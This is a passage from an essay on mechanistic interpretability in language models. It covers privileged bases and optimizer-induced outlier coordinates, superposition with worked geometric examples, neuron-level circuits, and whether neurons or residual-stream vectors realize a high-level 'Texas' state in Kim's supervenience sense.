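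All five of these models also had a single-scale RMSNorm and a modified attention function, and the result depends on both. In ordinary attention, the weights a token gives to earlier tokens must add up to one, so a component with nothing useful to attend to puts its weight somewhere harmless, usually on the first token. The modified function lets the weights add up to less than one. With OrthoAdam but ordinary attention, the kurtosis was 323. It was 188 with LayerNorm and 381 with an RMSNorm that has one gain per coordinate. In a Llama-style model of the same size, OrthoAdam alone left the kurtosis at tokens after the first unchanged at about 170, and only the combination lowered it to 6.9. Adam is a major cause but not the only one. The effect of the gains is unsurprising because they treat each coordinate separately. The effect of attention is harder to explain because nothing in attention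 is tied to the stream's coordinates.

Trained models may favour some coordinates partly because a large vector is useful at the first token. McClendon and colleagues build on an account in which gradients from all the later tokens that attend to the first token accumulate there during training. Normalization divides this gradient by the size of the token's vector, so a larger vector keeps the gradient smaller. That would explain why training makes the vector long, but not why it is long along one axis.

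The evidence also extends beyond small models. McClendon and colleagues cite Park and colleagues, who trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens with an optimizer chosen to avoid favouring any axes and did not see the usual outliers.

Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, proved that an update computed only from the current gradient matrix G respects every rotation exactly when it has the form H(GGᵀ)G. The function H depends only on GGᵀ, which stays the same when a rotation Q turns G into GQ. Gradient descent and Muon, an optimizer that rescales the gradient matrix as a whole, respect every rotation, but Adam, RMSProp, Lion and Adafactor do not. Singh then trained pairs of transformers that computed the same function but differed by a rotation inside each attention head. The two models stayed indistinguishable under gradient descent but separated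 at the first step under Adam. By the end of training with Adam, the products of weight matrices that determine their attention scores differed by 56 percent. Because this rotation is internal to attention, the experiment shows how Adam breaks a symmetry but does not show that outliers result.

Muon is now common in large-scale training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-4.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the models whose developers used it, and *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) adds Kimi K2, whose developers used a variant. Muon should make a model less likely to favour particular axes, but Gong and colleagues point out that developers often still use Adam-style updates for the embeddings, which write directly to the residual stream, and for the output matrix, which reads directly from it.

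Gong and colleagues' optimizer, ARO, computes a rotation from the gradient, applies a coordinate-wise rule in the rotated axes, and rotates the step back. In models with up to 8 billion active parameters, it trained 1.3 to 1.35 times as fast as AdamW, the usual version of Adam, and 1.1 to 1.15 times as fast as Muon. However, Zhang, Maes and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* that Adam trains transformers less well after a random rotation of the parameter space. OrthoAdam's random rotations did almost no harm, so the harm probably depends on how the rotation mixes the weights. The choice of axes can affect how a model learns even when it doesn't change what the finished model computes.

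### Three meanings of "privileged"

The word "privileged" covers at least three properties. The architecture privileges the MLP's neurons, because a nonlinear function acts on each one separately. The outlier coordinates are privileged because of how the model was trained, and rotating the finished model removes them without changing its answers. The rotated model still has a direction along which its activations are very large, but that direction no longer lines up with an axis.

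A direction can also be privileged by how the rest of the network uses it. This survives a rotation, because the weights that use the direction rotate with it. For example, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic used a method they call the Jacobian lens. For every token in the vocabulary, they computed the direction in the stream that, on average over a thousand prompts, most raises the chance of the model producing that token now or later. Only about 25 of these directions are meaningfully active at a time, and together they account for less than 10 percent of the variation in the activations.

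Lens directions have a large effect on what the model reports, despite their small share of the variance. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and name it. They split the vector for each concept into a part made of lens directions, which held 6 to 7 percent of the variance, and a remainder. When they swapped the first part for that of another item, the new item was among the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials. When they swapped the remainder instead, rescaled to the same size, the new item was among the top five in 5 percent of trials.

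The effect also appears in questions with an unspoken middle step, like the one about Dallas. When the prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", swapping the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 90 such prompts, exchanging the lens part of the middle step changed the answer to match in 61 percent of cases, and exchanging the remainder did so in 28 percent. When the experimenters held the relevant lens readings at their original values, exchanging the remainder changed the answer in only 6 percent of cases, so most of its effect had passed through the lens directions too.

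These directions don't carry everything. When the Spanish direction was swapped for the French one, the model called a Spanish passage French but still continued it in fluent Spanish. The lens also covers only single-token concepts, and Gurnee and colleagues regard it as an approximation of what the model uses.

Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, proposes a different privileged direction: the one the output matrix assigns to the token the model is about to predict. In 18 models, Guda found that the variation between prompts is organized around this direction. Scrambling the high-variance directions nearest to it changed the output immediately, while scrambling the next group changed it several tokens later. Guda's direction changes whenever the prediction does, so it also depends on role. But it is tied to the next token, and the middle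 step in the spider example doesn't have to appear in the output at all.

### Does a by-product of training count?

If a state counts as a Texas state because of its causes and effects, then privilege by role bears directly on what realizes it. Privilege by architecture matters when the computation treats coordinates separately. It is less clear whether privilege by training history matters.

The case against treating the favoured coordinates as what realizes the network's high-level states is that training could have favoured others without changing the roles those states play. McClendon and colleagues compared three copies of Pythia-410m trained from different random seeds, and no two shared any of their three largest coordinates. In the default copy, the largest coordinates had settled by about step 4,000 of 143,000 and were the same for ten unrelated passages of text. A coordinate that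 is extreme for every input cannot distinguish Texas from California by being extreme.

Outliers that arise as a by-product can still become useful. McClendon and colleagues cite evidence that they act as a fixed bias in attention, and that removing them can make a model worse. But their measurements suggest that at least one use doesn't depend on any single coordinate. When they removed the large coordinates one at a time, the gradient at the first token depended on the overall size of the vector, and removing the largest coordinate changed that size by only about 5 percent. A rotation preserves both the vector's size and the bias in attention.

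Low-precision arithmetic provides a better argument for counting the axes as part of what realizes a state. When Kaul and colleagues rounded the weights of their 1.4-billion-parameter models to four bits, the ordinary model's perplexity rose from 13.4 to about 3,578, while the perplexity of the model trained with OrthoAdam and the modified attention rose only from 13.3 to 13.6. In a model stored this way, the alignment of large values with the axes affects the model's behaviour. At full precision the alignment has almost no effect, so there it helps explain why the Texas state has its particular numbers but isn't part of what makes it a Texas state.

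Role is the better guide, but it does not supply a basis, because there are more lens directions than dimensions in the residual stream. The same activation vector can therefore be written as a mixture of them in many ways. Gurnee and colleagues choose a mixture of only a few directions, usually no more than 25, and describe the exact limit as somewhat arbitrary.

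## Superposition and what a feature depends on

The lens directions outnumber the dimensions of the residual stream, and a language model's features probably do too. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that language models contain information about people of very modest fame, presumably more such people than the models have neurons. If each of these people has a feature, along with each city and each plant, the features' directions cannot all be at right angles to one another, because a space of d dimensions has at most d such directions. A network represents features in superposition when it represents more of them than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap.

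Superposition and rotation are easy to confuse because both can make a single coordinate respond to several features. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish them with an example in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Two features lie along the two axes of a plane, so each coordinate holds the value of one feature. After a 45-degree rotation, each coordinate responds to both features. But the feature directions are still at right angles, and rotating back recovers both values exactly, so this is not superposition.

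More generally, let the columns of a matrix W be the feature directions, so that the entries of WᵀW are their pairwise dot products. Rotating every direction by R gives (RW)ᵀ(RW) = WᵀRᵀRW = WᵀW. The overlaps stay the same, so no rotation can create or remove superposition.

A basis gives each vector exactly one list of coordinates, and rotating a basis produces another basis. An overcomplete set spans the space with more directions than the space has dimensions, so each vector can be written as a weighted sum of those directions in infinitely many ways. Elhage and colleagues say that superposition occurs when the matrix W, which maps feature values to vectors, makes WᵀW non-invertible, so that different lists of feature values can produce the same vector. Shi and colleagues instead require that the directions overlap and that a decoder can recover each feature's value to a stated accuracy.

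### Patterns instead of units

The idea that a concept need not have its own unit is older than the transformer. In *Distributed Representations* (1986), Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart called the simplest scheme, which gives each entity one unit, a local representation. They thought many people assumed it was the best one because it was natural. In a chapter of *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986), Paul Smolensky argued that a concept can be a pattern of activity across many units, and that each unit can take part in the patterns for several concepts. His *On the Connectionist Reduction of Conscious Rule Interpretation* (1987) distinguished neural, subconceptual and conceptual levels of description.

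This argument does not need superposition, because the patterns could be at right angles and no more numerous than the units. Elhage and colleagues note that "distributed representation" has been used for codes with and without superposition. Their example has sixteen stimuli, made from four shapes in four colours. A local code needs sixteen units, one for each stimulus. A second code uses four units for shape and four for colour, so it represents the two properties separately. A third uses only four on-off units, whose 2⁴ = 16 patterns are just enough to give each stimulus its own. They liken this third code to superposition. It needs the fewest units, but it fails when two items appear together. If a red triangle is 0001 and a red square is 0010, a picture containing both might produce 0011, which is the pattern for a different stimulus.

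### Three features in two dimensions

The same trade-off appears with three features in a plane. Place their directions at 120 degrees to one another:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

The dot product of any two feature directions is −0.5. The network's state is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by the feature's value. If only the first feature is active, with value 1, the state is (1, 0) and the readings along the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The two negative readings are interference, which occurs because the absent features' directions overlap with the first feature's direction. ReLU sets these readings to zero, which gives the correct value for all three features.

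| Active features | State | Readings | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| First | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With two features active, ReLU picks out the right ones but gives each only half its value. A better decoder subtracts the smallest reading from all three and multiplies the results by two thirds, which turns 0.5, 0.5 and −1 into 1, 1 and 0. This works because the three directions add up to zero, so raising all three feature values by the same amount doesn't change the state. Only one of the lists of feature values that produce a given state has no negatives and at least one zero, and this decoder returns it.

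No decoder can recover the features in the last row, because when all three are equally active their directions cancel and the state is the same as when none is active. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with colours, using the same three directions for red, green and blue. A dark red, with amounts (1/3, 0, 0), and a salmon pink, with amounts (1, 2/3, 2/3), both give the vector (1/3, 0). If each colour can contain at most two of the primaries, each vector stands for only one colour, but the scheme can no longer represent salmon or white.

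### Readings, lists and supervenience

Suppose a network stored Texas, California and New York along these three directions. Its high-level state could be described by the three readings, or by the list of values it was meant to store, which shows which of the three places the text has brought up. The readings supervene on the vector because each is a dot product with it, but the list does not, because a text that activates all three features and a text that activates none give different lists and the same vector. Kim's supervenience premise, with the vector as the low-level state, is therefore true of the readings and false of the list.

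The input and the weights fix everything that happens in a run, including the list, so the list supervenes on the run as a whole. A defender of the list could therefore say that the vector is too narrow a base, but then the vector alone no longer realizes the list. The wider base also does not make the list a better candidate for a cause. Later layers receive the vector, so a difference between two lists that leaves the vector unchanged cannot affect the answer through the vector. In a transformer, the information missing from the vector could still reach the answer from other token positions, but then states at those positions would realize it.

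The defender could instead appeal to sparsity. If no text activates all three features at once, each vector that actually occurs corresponds to only one list. But that correspondence depends on the texts as well as the network, and an unusual prompt or an intervention could produce a vector that fits more than one list. Kim's argument requires a P that guarantees M in those cases too, so something computed from the vector is a safer choice for M than the list.

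Even so, the Texas reading may not be enough by itself. The first feature has a reading of 0.5 when it is active alone with value 0.5, and also when both it and the second feature are active with value 1. The other two readings differ between these cases. They are both −0.25 when the first feature is active alone, and 0.5 and −1 when the second is active too. So whether Texas is fully present depends on the readings of the other features, and on which other features share the space.

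### Many vectors with one reading

A reading is a single number, so many vectors can have the same one. Along the direction (0.6, 0.8), for example, the vectors (3, 4), (5, 2.5) and (0, 6.25) all have a reading of 5, as does every other point on the line through them. In a residual stream with 4,096 coordinates, the vectors r with a reading of 5 along a direction w satisfy one equation, w · r = 5, and form a set with 4,095 dimensions. If w has length one, they are the vectors 5w + v, where v is any vector at right angles to w.

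This is multiple realization inside one network. In the Dallas example, v could encode the request for a capital, the language of the prompt and much else. A prompt about the largest city in the same state could have the same Texas reading with a different v. Philosophers' examples usually compare different species, but a language model with fixed weights can realize the same reading differently from one prompt to the next. Fixing an independent reading removes only one dimension of freedom, so fixing 25 of them still leaves 4,071.

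Fixing 4,096 independent readings determines the vector, and therefore the readings of all the remaining features. Features in an overcomplete set therefore can't all vary independently, as coordinates in a basis can. In the triangle, the three readings always add up to zero, so no intervention on the vector can raise the Texas reading while holding the other two fixed.

The side effects can be much smaller in a large space. If n directions of length one share d dimensions, the largest overlap between any two is at least

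√((n − d) / (d(n − 1))).

The Welch bound is a lower limit on the size of the largest overlap between any two of a set of unit-length directions. For three directions in a plane it is 0.5, so placing them 120 degrees apart spreads them as well as possible. For a million directions in 4,096 dimensions it is about 0.016. If a model achieved overlaps this small, moving along one feature's direction far enough to raise its reading by 1 would change any other reading by at most 0.016.

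But small overlaps can add up. If 64 active features each overlapped with an absent one by 0.016 and all pushed its reading upwards, the absent feature would have a reading of about 1. Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved results of this kind for features that are either on or off. If the directions are equally spaced at the smallest possible overlap, a single ReLU step can identify any combination of up to about √d active features. If the active features are random and a small chance of error is acceptable, the limit rises to about d / log n. With the numbers above, and ignoring constant factors, the limits are 64 features in the worst case and about 300 in the typical case.

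An outside analyst with a better algorithm can recover more features from a vector than a linear map can. Shi and colleagues report that a linear map needs a number of dimensions that grows almost with the square of the number of active features, whereas methods that search for the sparsest explanation of the vector need a number roughly proportional to the number of active features. A network's next layer applies a linear map and a simple nonlinear function, so it may not be able to use every feature the analyst can find. A feature that only the analyst can recover still supervenes on the vector, but that doesn't mean it affects the model's answer.

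### What small networks learned

Elhage and colleagues trained networks small enough that they could choose the features themselves. An input x is a list of n feature values. Each value is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and is otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into a vector h with fewer dimensions and then tries to rebuild it:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

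Here b is a list of learned biases. Training minimizes the squared difference between x and x′, weighted by each feature's importance. A second version omits the ReLU for comparison.

The linear version never used superposition. It stored the most important features, as many as it had dimensions, and ignored the rest. The ReLU version did the same when features were usually active, but stored more as they became sparser. With five features and two dimensions, it stored the four most important features as two pairs of opposite directions at 80 percent sparsity, and all five as a pentagon at 90 percent.

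This follows from the training loss. When only feature i is active, with value 1, its interference with feature j adds (Wⱼ · Wᵢ)² to the linear network's loss, multiplied by j's importance. With the ReLU, the squared term becomes ReLU(Wⱼ · Wᵢ + bⱼ)². For an overlap of −0.5, the term is 0.25 in the linear network but zero in the ReLU network if the bias is zero. Small positive overlaps, like those between neighbours in the pentagon, increase the ReLU network's loss, but a slightly negative bias can cancel them. Interference remains a problem when several features are active together, so superposition lowers the total loss only if that is rare.

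Shi and colleagues work through an even smaller case, with two features in one dimension. Each feature is on with probability p, and their directions are 1 and −1. A ReLU decoder fails only when both are on, so the total expected error is 2p². A network that stored one feature perfectly and always guessed zero for the other would have an error of p. If p is 0.01, superposition reduces the error from 0.01 to 0.0002. By contrast, a linear decoder can explain at most half of the variation in either feature, however rare the features are. A weak result from a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, therefore doesn't show that a feature is absent.

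Elhage and colleagues found that the best arrangement of features changes abruptly as their sparsity and importance vary. When there were many equally important features, the networks arranged them in regular shapes, including pairs, triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons. Features that tended to occur together were at right angles where possible, while those that never occurred together pointed in opposite directions. In a network with ten dimensions and two groups of ten features, where the features in each group always occurred together, each group formed an almost orthogonal basis. The active features could then act as a basis on any single input, but which basis applied would depend on the topic. If something similar happens in language models, the features for Texas and California would be natural candidates for sharing dimensions when texts tend to be about only one of them.

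Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced the basic results. Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to carry over to real networks but were much less sure about the geometry. Most of their experiments used independent features, and reconstructing an input is much simpler than predicting text. In another experiment, however, their networks learned to compute the absolute values of features in superposition, which shows that superposition can support computation as well as storage.

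### Superposition in trained language models

Nobody has a complete list of a trained model's features, so the evidence for superposition in trained models is less direct. One piece of evidence is that many neurons respond to several unrelated things, as the toy networks predict. Word vectors provide another. Ivanitskiy and colleagues cite work in which the vector for "tie" was a mixture of more basic directions. The most important of these lay close to words about clothing and words about competition records.

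The largest efforts to find the directions use sparse autoencoders. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) describes applying autoencoders with up to 34 million features to Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model. But researchers choose the size of an autoencoder, so the number of directions is not a count of what the model represents. Shi and colleagues report that autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several standard tests. Good scores on those tests are therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the directions the model uses. Interventions like the Texas and California swap are stronger evidence, because changing a particular state changes the answer.

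Superposition also complicates explanations of how one feature produces another. If two directions overlap, a weight that responds to one will also respond to the other, so some of the apparent connections between features are by-products of the overlap. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call these interference weights and consider them a central obstacle to explaining a model's behaviour in general. They say they studied attribution graphs, which trace the steps behind a single answer, mainly to avoid these weights. Lindsey and colleagues used such graphs in their Dallas study, so their account of the Texas state is best supported for the prompts they examined.

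Many features behave like directions, but not everything a model represents has to take this form. Ivanitskiy and colleagues note that some interpretable features have a more complicated geometry than a single direction. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) gives each concept its own map from possible values to vectors. It treats the model's activation as the sum of one vector for each concept and another for everything else in the text. This is still superposition in the sense that the representations add up and can share dimensions, but a concept's values may trace a curve inside a subspace with several dimensions. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) go further by defining a feature as a subspace and leaving it to experiments to establish whether the subspace means anything.

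For example, a network could represent the days of the week as seven equally spaced points on a circle. If Monday is at (1, 0), then Tuesday and Sunday have the same first coordinate, about 0.62, and differ only in the sign of the second. The first coordinate alone cannot distinguish them, but the two coordinates together identify the day. A position in the plane then realizes "Tuesday", and in a stream with 4,096 coordinates, the vectors that share that position form a 4,094-dimensional set.

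## Neuron activations as the realizer

Neuron activations are an attractive choice for P because rotating the residual stream leaves them unchanged, and the state that realizes "Texas" should not depend on the choice of axes. The architecture also fixes the neurons' own axes, as the ReLU example showed.

What happens at one neuron is also a definite step in the computation. Most recent models, including Llama 3.1, use a gated MLP. Each neuron computes two weighted sums of the stream's coordinates, passes one of them through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the results:

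hₖ = σ(gₖ · r) × (uₖ · r).

Unlike a ReLU neuron, a gated neuron can have a strongly negative activation, and its activation may be positive on one kind of text and negative on another. These signs are a convention, because negating both uₖ and the neuron's fixed output vector negates hₖ without changing what the neuron adds to the stream.

### Circuits made of neurons

A circuit is a small set of a network's internal units, and the connections between them, that accounts for the network's behaviour on some task. Researchers had mostly built circuits from sparse autoencoder features because they believed that neurons were too hard to interpret and that a circuit would need too many of them. Arora and colleagues tested the belief about circuit size on Llama 3.1 8B.

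The task was subject-verb agreement. Each example was a pair of sentence openings, one with a singular subject and one with a plural subject, such as "The parent" and "The parents", which call for "is" and "are". In harder examples, another noun comes between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". The measure m was the model's score for the correct verb form minus its score for the other form. Arora and colleagues estimated each neuron's effect on m from 300 pairs, put the highest-ranking neurons in the circuit, and tested the circuit on 40 other pairs.

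To test a circuit C, they set every neuron outside it to its average activation over a dataset and let the rest of the model run. Let m(C) be the average score in that condition and m(full) the score of the untouched model. Let m(∅) be the score when every neuron has its average activation, and m(rest) the score when only the circuit's neurons do. Then

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(full) − m(∅)),

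completeness = (m(rest) − m(∅)) / (m(full) − m(∅)).

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1, because it restores the original behaviour on its own, and a completeness of 0, because the other neurons cannot produce the behaviour without it. Suppose the full model scores 5, the model with every neuron set to its average activation scores 1, the circuit scores 4.8, and the remaining neurons score 1.2. The faithfulness is (4.8 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.95 and the completeness is (1.2 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.05.

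Circuits made of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits made of coordinates of the MLP's output, and the hundredfold difference also appeared in two Gemma 2 models. The MLP's output is the sum of what its neurons add to the stream, but each neuron's output vector is usually spread over many of the stream's coordinates, so a few coordinates cannot isolate a few neurons. Arora and colleagues likewise suggest that activations work better because their basis is privileged.

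When Arora and colleagues first ranked units by integrated gradients, circuits made of autoencoder features were still somewhat smaller than circuits made of neurons. Integrated gradients averages the gradient over several steps between a unit's value on one sentence of a pair and its value on the other. They then switched to RelP, which replaces each nonlinear operation with a linear one that gives the same output on the given input. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave near-perfect faithfulness and completeness, which closed the gap in circuit size. The model has about 459,000 neurons at every token position.

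### The Dallas question with features and with neurons

Lindsey and colleagues studied the Dallas question with a 30-million-feature transcoder, a network trained to imitate MLP layers using features of which only a few are active at a time. They sorted features with related meanings into groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital", then suppressed one group at a time in Claude itself. Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the "say a capital" group, and the model named the capitals of other states. For the swap that produced "Sacramento", they took the California features from the same question asked about Oakland.

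Arora and colleagues tested this in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model trained to follow instructions. They kept each neuron whose estimated contribution was at least 0.5 percent of the summed scores of the five most likely next tokens. From the resulting 257 neurons, they picked 23 by hand based on automatically generated descriptions. These fell into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found. Arora and colleagues then multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. Scaling any group except "state" changed the model's top answer.

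| What the experimenters changed | Features in Claude 3.5 Haiku | Neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Texas group | Suppressing it and activating California features gave "Sacramento" | Suppressing its two neurons gave capitals of other states |
| "Say a capital" group | Suppressing it gave answers that were not capitals | Rescaling one of its four neurons gave the state instead of its capital on most of 50 similar questions |

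The neuron version avoids one weakness of the earlier study. A transcoder only approximates the model, so Lindsey and colleagues had to add error terms that nobody can interpret, whereas the neurons are part of the model itself. But the intervention in the feature version was more informative. Scaling down the Texas neurons shows that the answer depends on them, while swapping the Texas features for another state's also shows that the model then answers with that state's capital.

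### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

A polysemantic neuron responds to several apparently unrelated things. An Alignment Forum post, *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, describes an attempt to explain GPT-2's 307,000 neurons with GPT-4. The short explanations GPT-4 wrote captured more than half of the variation in activation for only 5,203 neurons, under 2 percent. The circuits of Arora and colleagues also contain polysemantic neurons. One neuron in the Dallas group mainly concerns Houston, according to its description. A neuron in the grammar circuit activates negatively on plural subjects in English and positively on plural forms of "can" in Spanish and Portuguese.

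An activation that occurs both in a text about Texas and in one about something else doesn't guarantee that the Texas state is present. A polysemantic neuron therefore cannot be P by itself, though a set of such neurons still could be. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) give an example from Gemma 3 4B in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. When the model translates the Russian word for "red", no neuron in layer 22 represents only red, but three polysemantic neurons are active together. Transcoder features that mix two to four neurons pick out red more cleanly.

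The other results are mixed. A neuron's strongest activations were about as consistent in meaning as a transcoder feature's, but its weaker ones were much less so. In a test of detecting 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature activated most strongly on the right phrase in 75.6 percent of cases, while the best neuron almost never did.

On the other hand, many transcoder features were near-copies of single neurons. In the later layers of most of the models, these copies accounted for about half or more of all feature activity, but in early layers few features matched a neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained pairs of transcoders from different random seeds, and most of the features that both transcoders in a pair found were copies of neurons. Other features varied more between runs, so they are less likely to correspond to anything definite in the model.

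### Which neurons, on which prompts

Arora and colleagues define a circuit so that its neurons can change with the input, and the Dallas experiment does not show that the same two neurons would carry "Texas" in a question about the state's largest city. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked for groups of neurons that recur across prompts. They ran ten million prompts through Llama 3.1 8B, recorded which neurons contributed most to each prediction, and grouped neurons that often appeared together. They then tested the groups on ten million new prompts.

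One group of six neurons, each in a different layer, makes the model choose a word beginning with a vowel after "an". Shilov and colleagues used the KL divergence to measure how much an intervention changed the model's predictions, with zero meaning no change. Setting the six neurons to zero gave a median divergence of 4.99. The six layers have 86,016 neurons, but setting all the others to zero, except four that are active on a large share of prompts, gave only 0.053.

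The neurons in this group can partly replace one another. Keeping only the strongest neuron gave an average divergence of 0.68, compared with 4.56 when all six were removed. Yet removing that neuron and keeping the other five made almost no difference. This resembles the firing squad, because different subsets of the neurons would each have been nearly enough. The overdetermination is among parts of the low-level state, so it doesn't bear on whether M and P compete, but it makes it hard to say exactly which neurons P includes. Other groups are less redundant. In a group that copies names from earlier in the text, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

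Groups of at most 128 neurons accounted for the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3 percent of the new prompts, and of twelve or more layers on 3.3 percent. Shuffled groups accounted for at least one layer on about 3 percent. A language model sorted some of the groups by function. Common phrases made up 31.3 percent of the prompts that these groups explained, and retrieval and computation, the class the Dallas question seems to belong to, made up 2.9 percent.

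Neurons may explain more than these figures show. Shilov and colleagues examined only the last token of each prompt, and their method may miss behaviours that were rare in their data or neurons that work together across positions. Some groups of neurons serve more than one task. Earlier work found 28 neurons in layer 18 that help the model add ordinary numbers and also hours, months and weekdays. When Shabalin and Piotrowski removed the contributions of transcoder features that match these neurons, accuracy on sums fell from 94.3 to 30.6 percent.

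### What the neurons leave out

Attention has no neurons in the sense used here, yet only attention can move information from the word "Dallas" to the position where the model answers. Attention is made up of parallel units called heads. Mueller and colleagues note that a head's output has many dimensions and that a head almost always serves several purposes. A list of neurons therefore omits a large part of how the model gets from question to answer.

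A high faithfulness score doesn't make up for this omission, because the baseline m(∅) comes from a model whose neurons are all held at their averages while attention still runs. A faithfulness of 1 means that the 200 neurons do as well as all the neurons when attention is running. Both teams also set aside neurons that are active on a large share of inputs. Arora and colleagues removed twelve of these from their Dallas circuits by hand, and three of the four that Shilov and colleagues kept active in the "an" experiment are among those twelve. Like the weights, such neurons are best treated as part of the background that M and P share.

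The neurons of a single layer also hold only part of the state at that point. One of the two Texas neurons is in layer 6 and the other is in layer 21. The layer 6 neuron's output can stay in the stream while the neurons of layer 12, for example, respond to something else. Two runs could then have identical activations throughout layer 12 even though only one has "Texas" in its stream. So the Texas state does not supervene on the neurons of a single layer.

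A wider base would include all the neurons up to a given layer. Their activations, together with the input tokens and the weights, determine the contents of the residual stream, because attention computes its output from earlier contents of the same stream. This holds only if nobody changes the stream directly. If an experimenter adds a vector for California to the stream after layer 12, the model may answer "Sacramento" even though every earlier neuron has the activation it would have had for Texas. The California state would then be present, but no neurons up to that point would realize it.

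### One occasion, several layers

Kim's P is present at the same moment as M, but layer 21 computes its activations after layer 6. If P includes both Texas neurons, it is a short process, and an earlier part of it may help cause a later part. One could instead say that each layer has its own Texas state with its own realizer. Each P would then occupy a single moment but include only one neuron, whose contribution means "Texas" only in combination with the rest of the stream. The most defensible neuron-level realizer is a pattern of activations on one run, at particular token positions, together with whatever else the stream contains at the time.

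Circuit-finding methods don't quite look for such a pattern. They select neurons by how much they contribute to an answer, and a cut-off lower than the chosen 0.5 percent would admit more neurons. A follow-up by Arora and colleagues, *ADAG* (2026), groups a circuit's neurons automatically instead of by hand, but it still starts from a cut-off. Faithfulness also tests whether a circuit is enough when every other neuron has its average activation, but a realizer has to guarantee the high-level state whatever activations the other neurons have.

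Subject-verb agreement is also a favourable case for neurons. It is common and exact, with only two possible answers, and Shilov and colleagues suspect that these are the behaviours for which a model can reserve a few neurons. A sparse circuit for "is" and "are" is therefore weak evidence about what realizes "Texas". The Dallas circuit covers only one kind of question.

How well neurons match high-level states also depends on training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with most of their weights forced to zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. The circuits they found often contained neurons and residual stream coordinates that corresponded to natural concepts, but making the weights sparser made the models less capable. The architecture of ordinary transformers privileges neurons just as much,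 but most of their neurons are much harder to match with a concept.

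## Residual-stream vectors as the realizer

The residual stream includes the output of attention, which a list of neurons leaves out. Together with the weights, the residual-stream vectors at all positions after a given layer determine the scores for the next token. The vector at one position is not enough, because later attention layers also use vectors at other positions. The full set of vectors therefore fits a version of causal closure stated in terms of activations better than the neurons of a single layer do.

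Even at a single position, "the state of the residual stream" can mean the whole vector, its projection onto a subspace, or its component along one direction.

### The vector, its part in a subspace, and its reading

Suppose a residual stream has three coordinates. The Texas direction is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the California direction is (0.8, −0.6, 0), so the first two coordinates together encode which state the text is about. The third coordinate is positive when the question is about the state's capital and negative when it is about the largest city.

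| Question | Whole vector | Part in the plane | Texas reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing Dallas | (3, 4, 2) | (3, 4, 0) | 5 |
| Largest city of the state containing Dallas | (3, 4, −2) | (3, 4, 0) | 5 |
| Capital of the state containing Dallas, with a mention of San Francisco | (5, 2.5, 2) | (5, 2.5, 0) | 5 |

The whole vector differs between the capital question and the largest-city question, but the high-level state "the state is Texas" is the same in both. The vector and the Texas state are therefore distinct, and Kim's argument applies in full. But the vector is enough to produce the answer partly because it includes information unrelated to Texas, such as the request for a capital.

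The part of the vector in the plane leaves out the request, but it can still differ from the high-level state. Mentioning San Francisco raises the California reading from 0 to 2.5 and leaves the Texas reading at 5. If the later layers still treat the state as Texas, two positions in the plane realize the same high-level state. The part in the plane can then also compete with the Texas state, although it differs from that state much less than the full vector does.

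If the high-level state M is "Texas is present with strength 5", then M is identical to the reading, and neither can exclude the other. If M is just "Texas is present", it holds for readings of both 5 and 6, so it is distinct from each of them. In Kim's terms, M and the reading then differ in order but not in level, because both are properties of the same vector.

One could object that representing Texas involves more than having a certain number. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the vehicle of a representation, the internal state that does the representing, from its content, what the state is about, and notes that researchers use "feature" for both. A reading is a vehicle. It is about Texas because of its links to texts that mention Texas and to answers such as "Austin", and the vector alone does not contain those links.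 Identifying M with the reading therefore gives M the vehicle's effects, but it leaves open Dretske's question about the singer, whether the state has those effects because of its content.

Williams and colleagues also doubt that a network has one true division into parts and think that the best division depends on what a researcher wants to explain or control. That is reasonable advice for choosing among the three descriptions in an experiment, but it doesn't settle which of them, if any, is identical to the Texas state.

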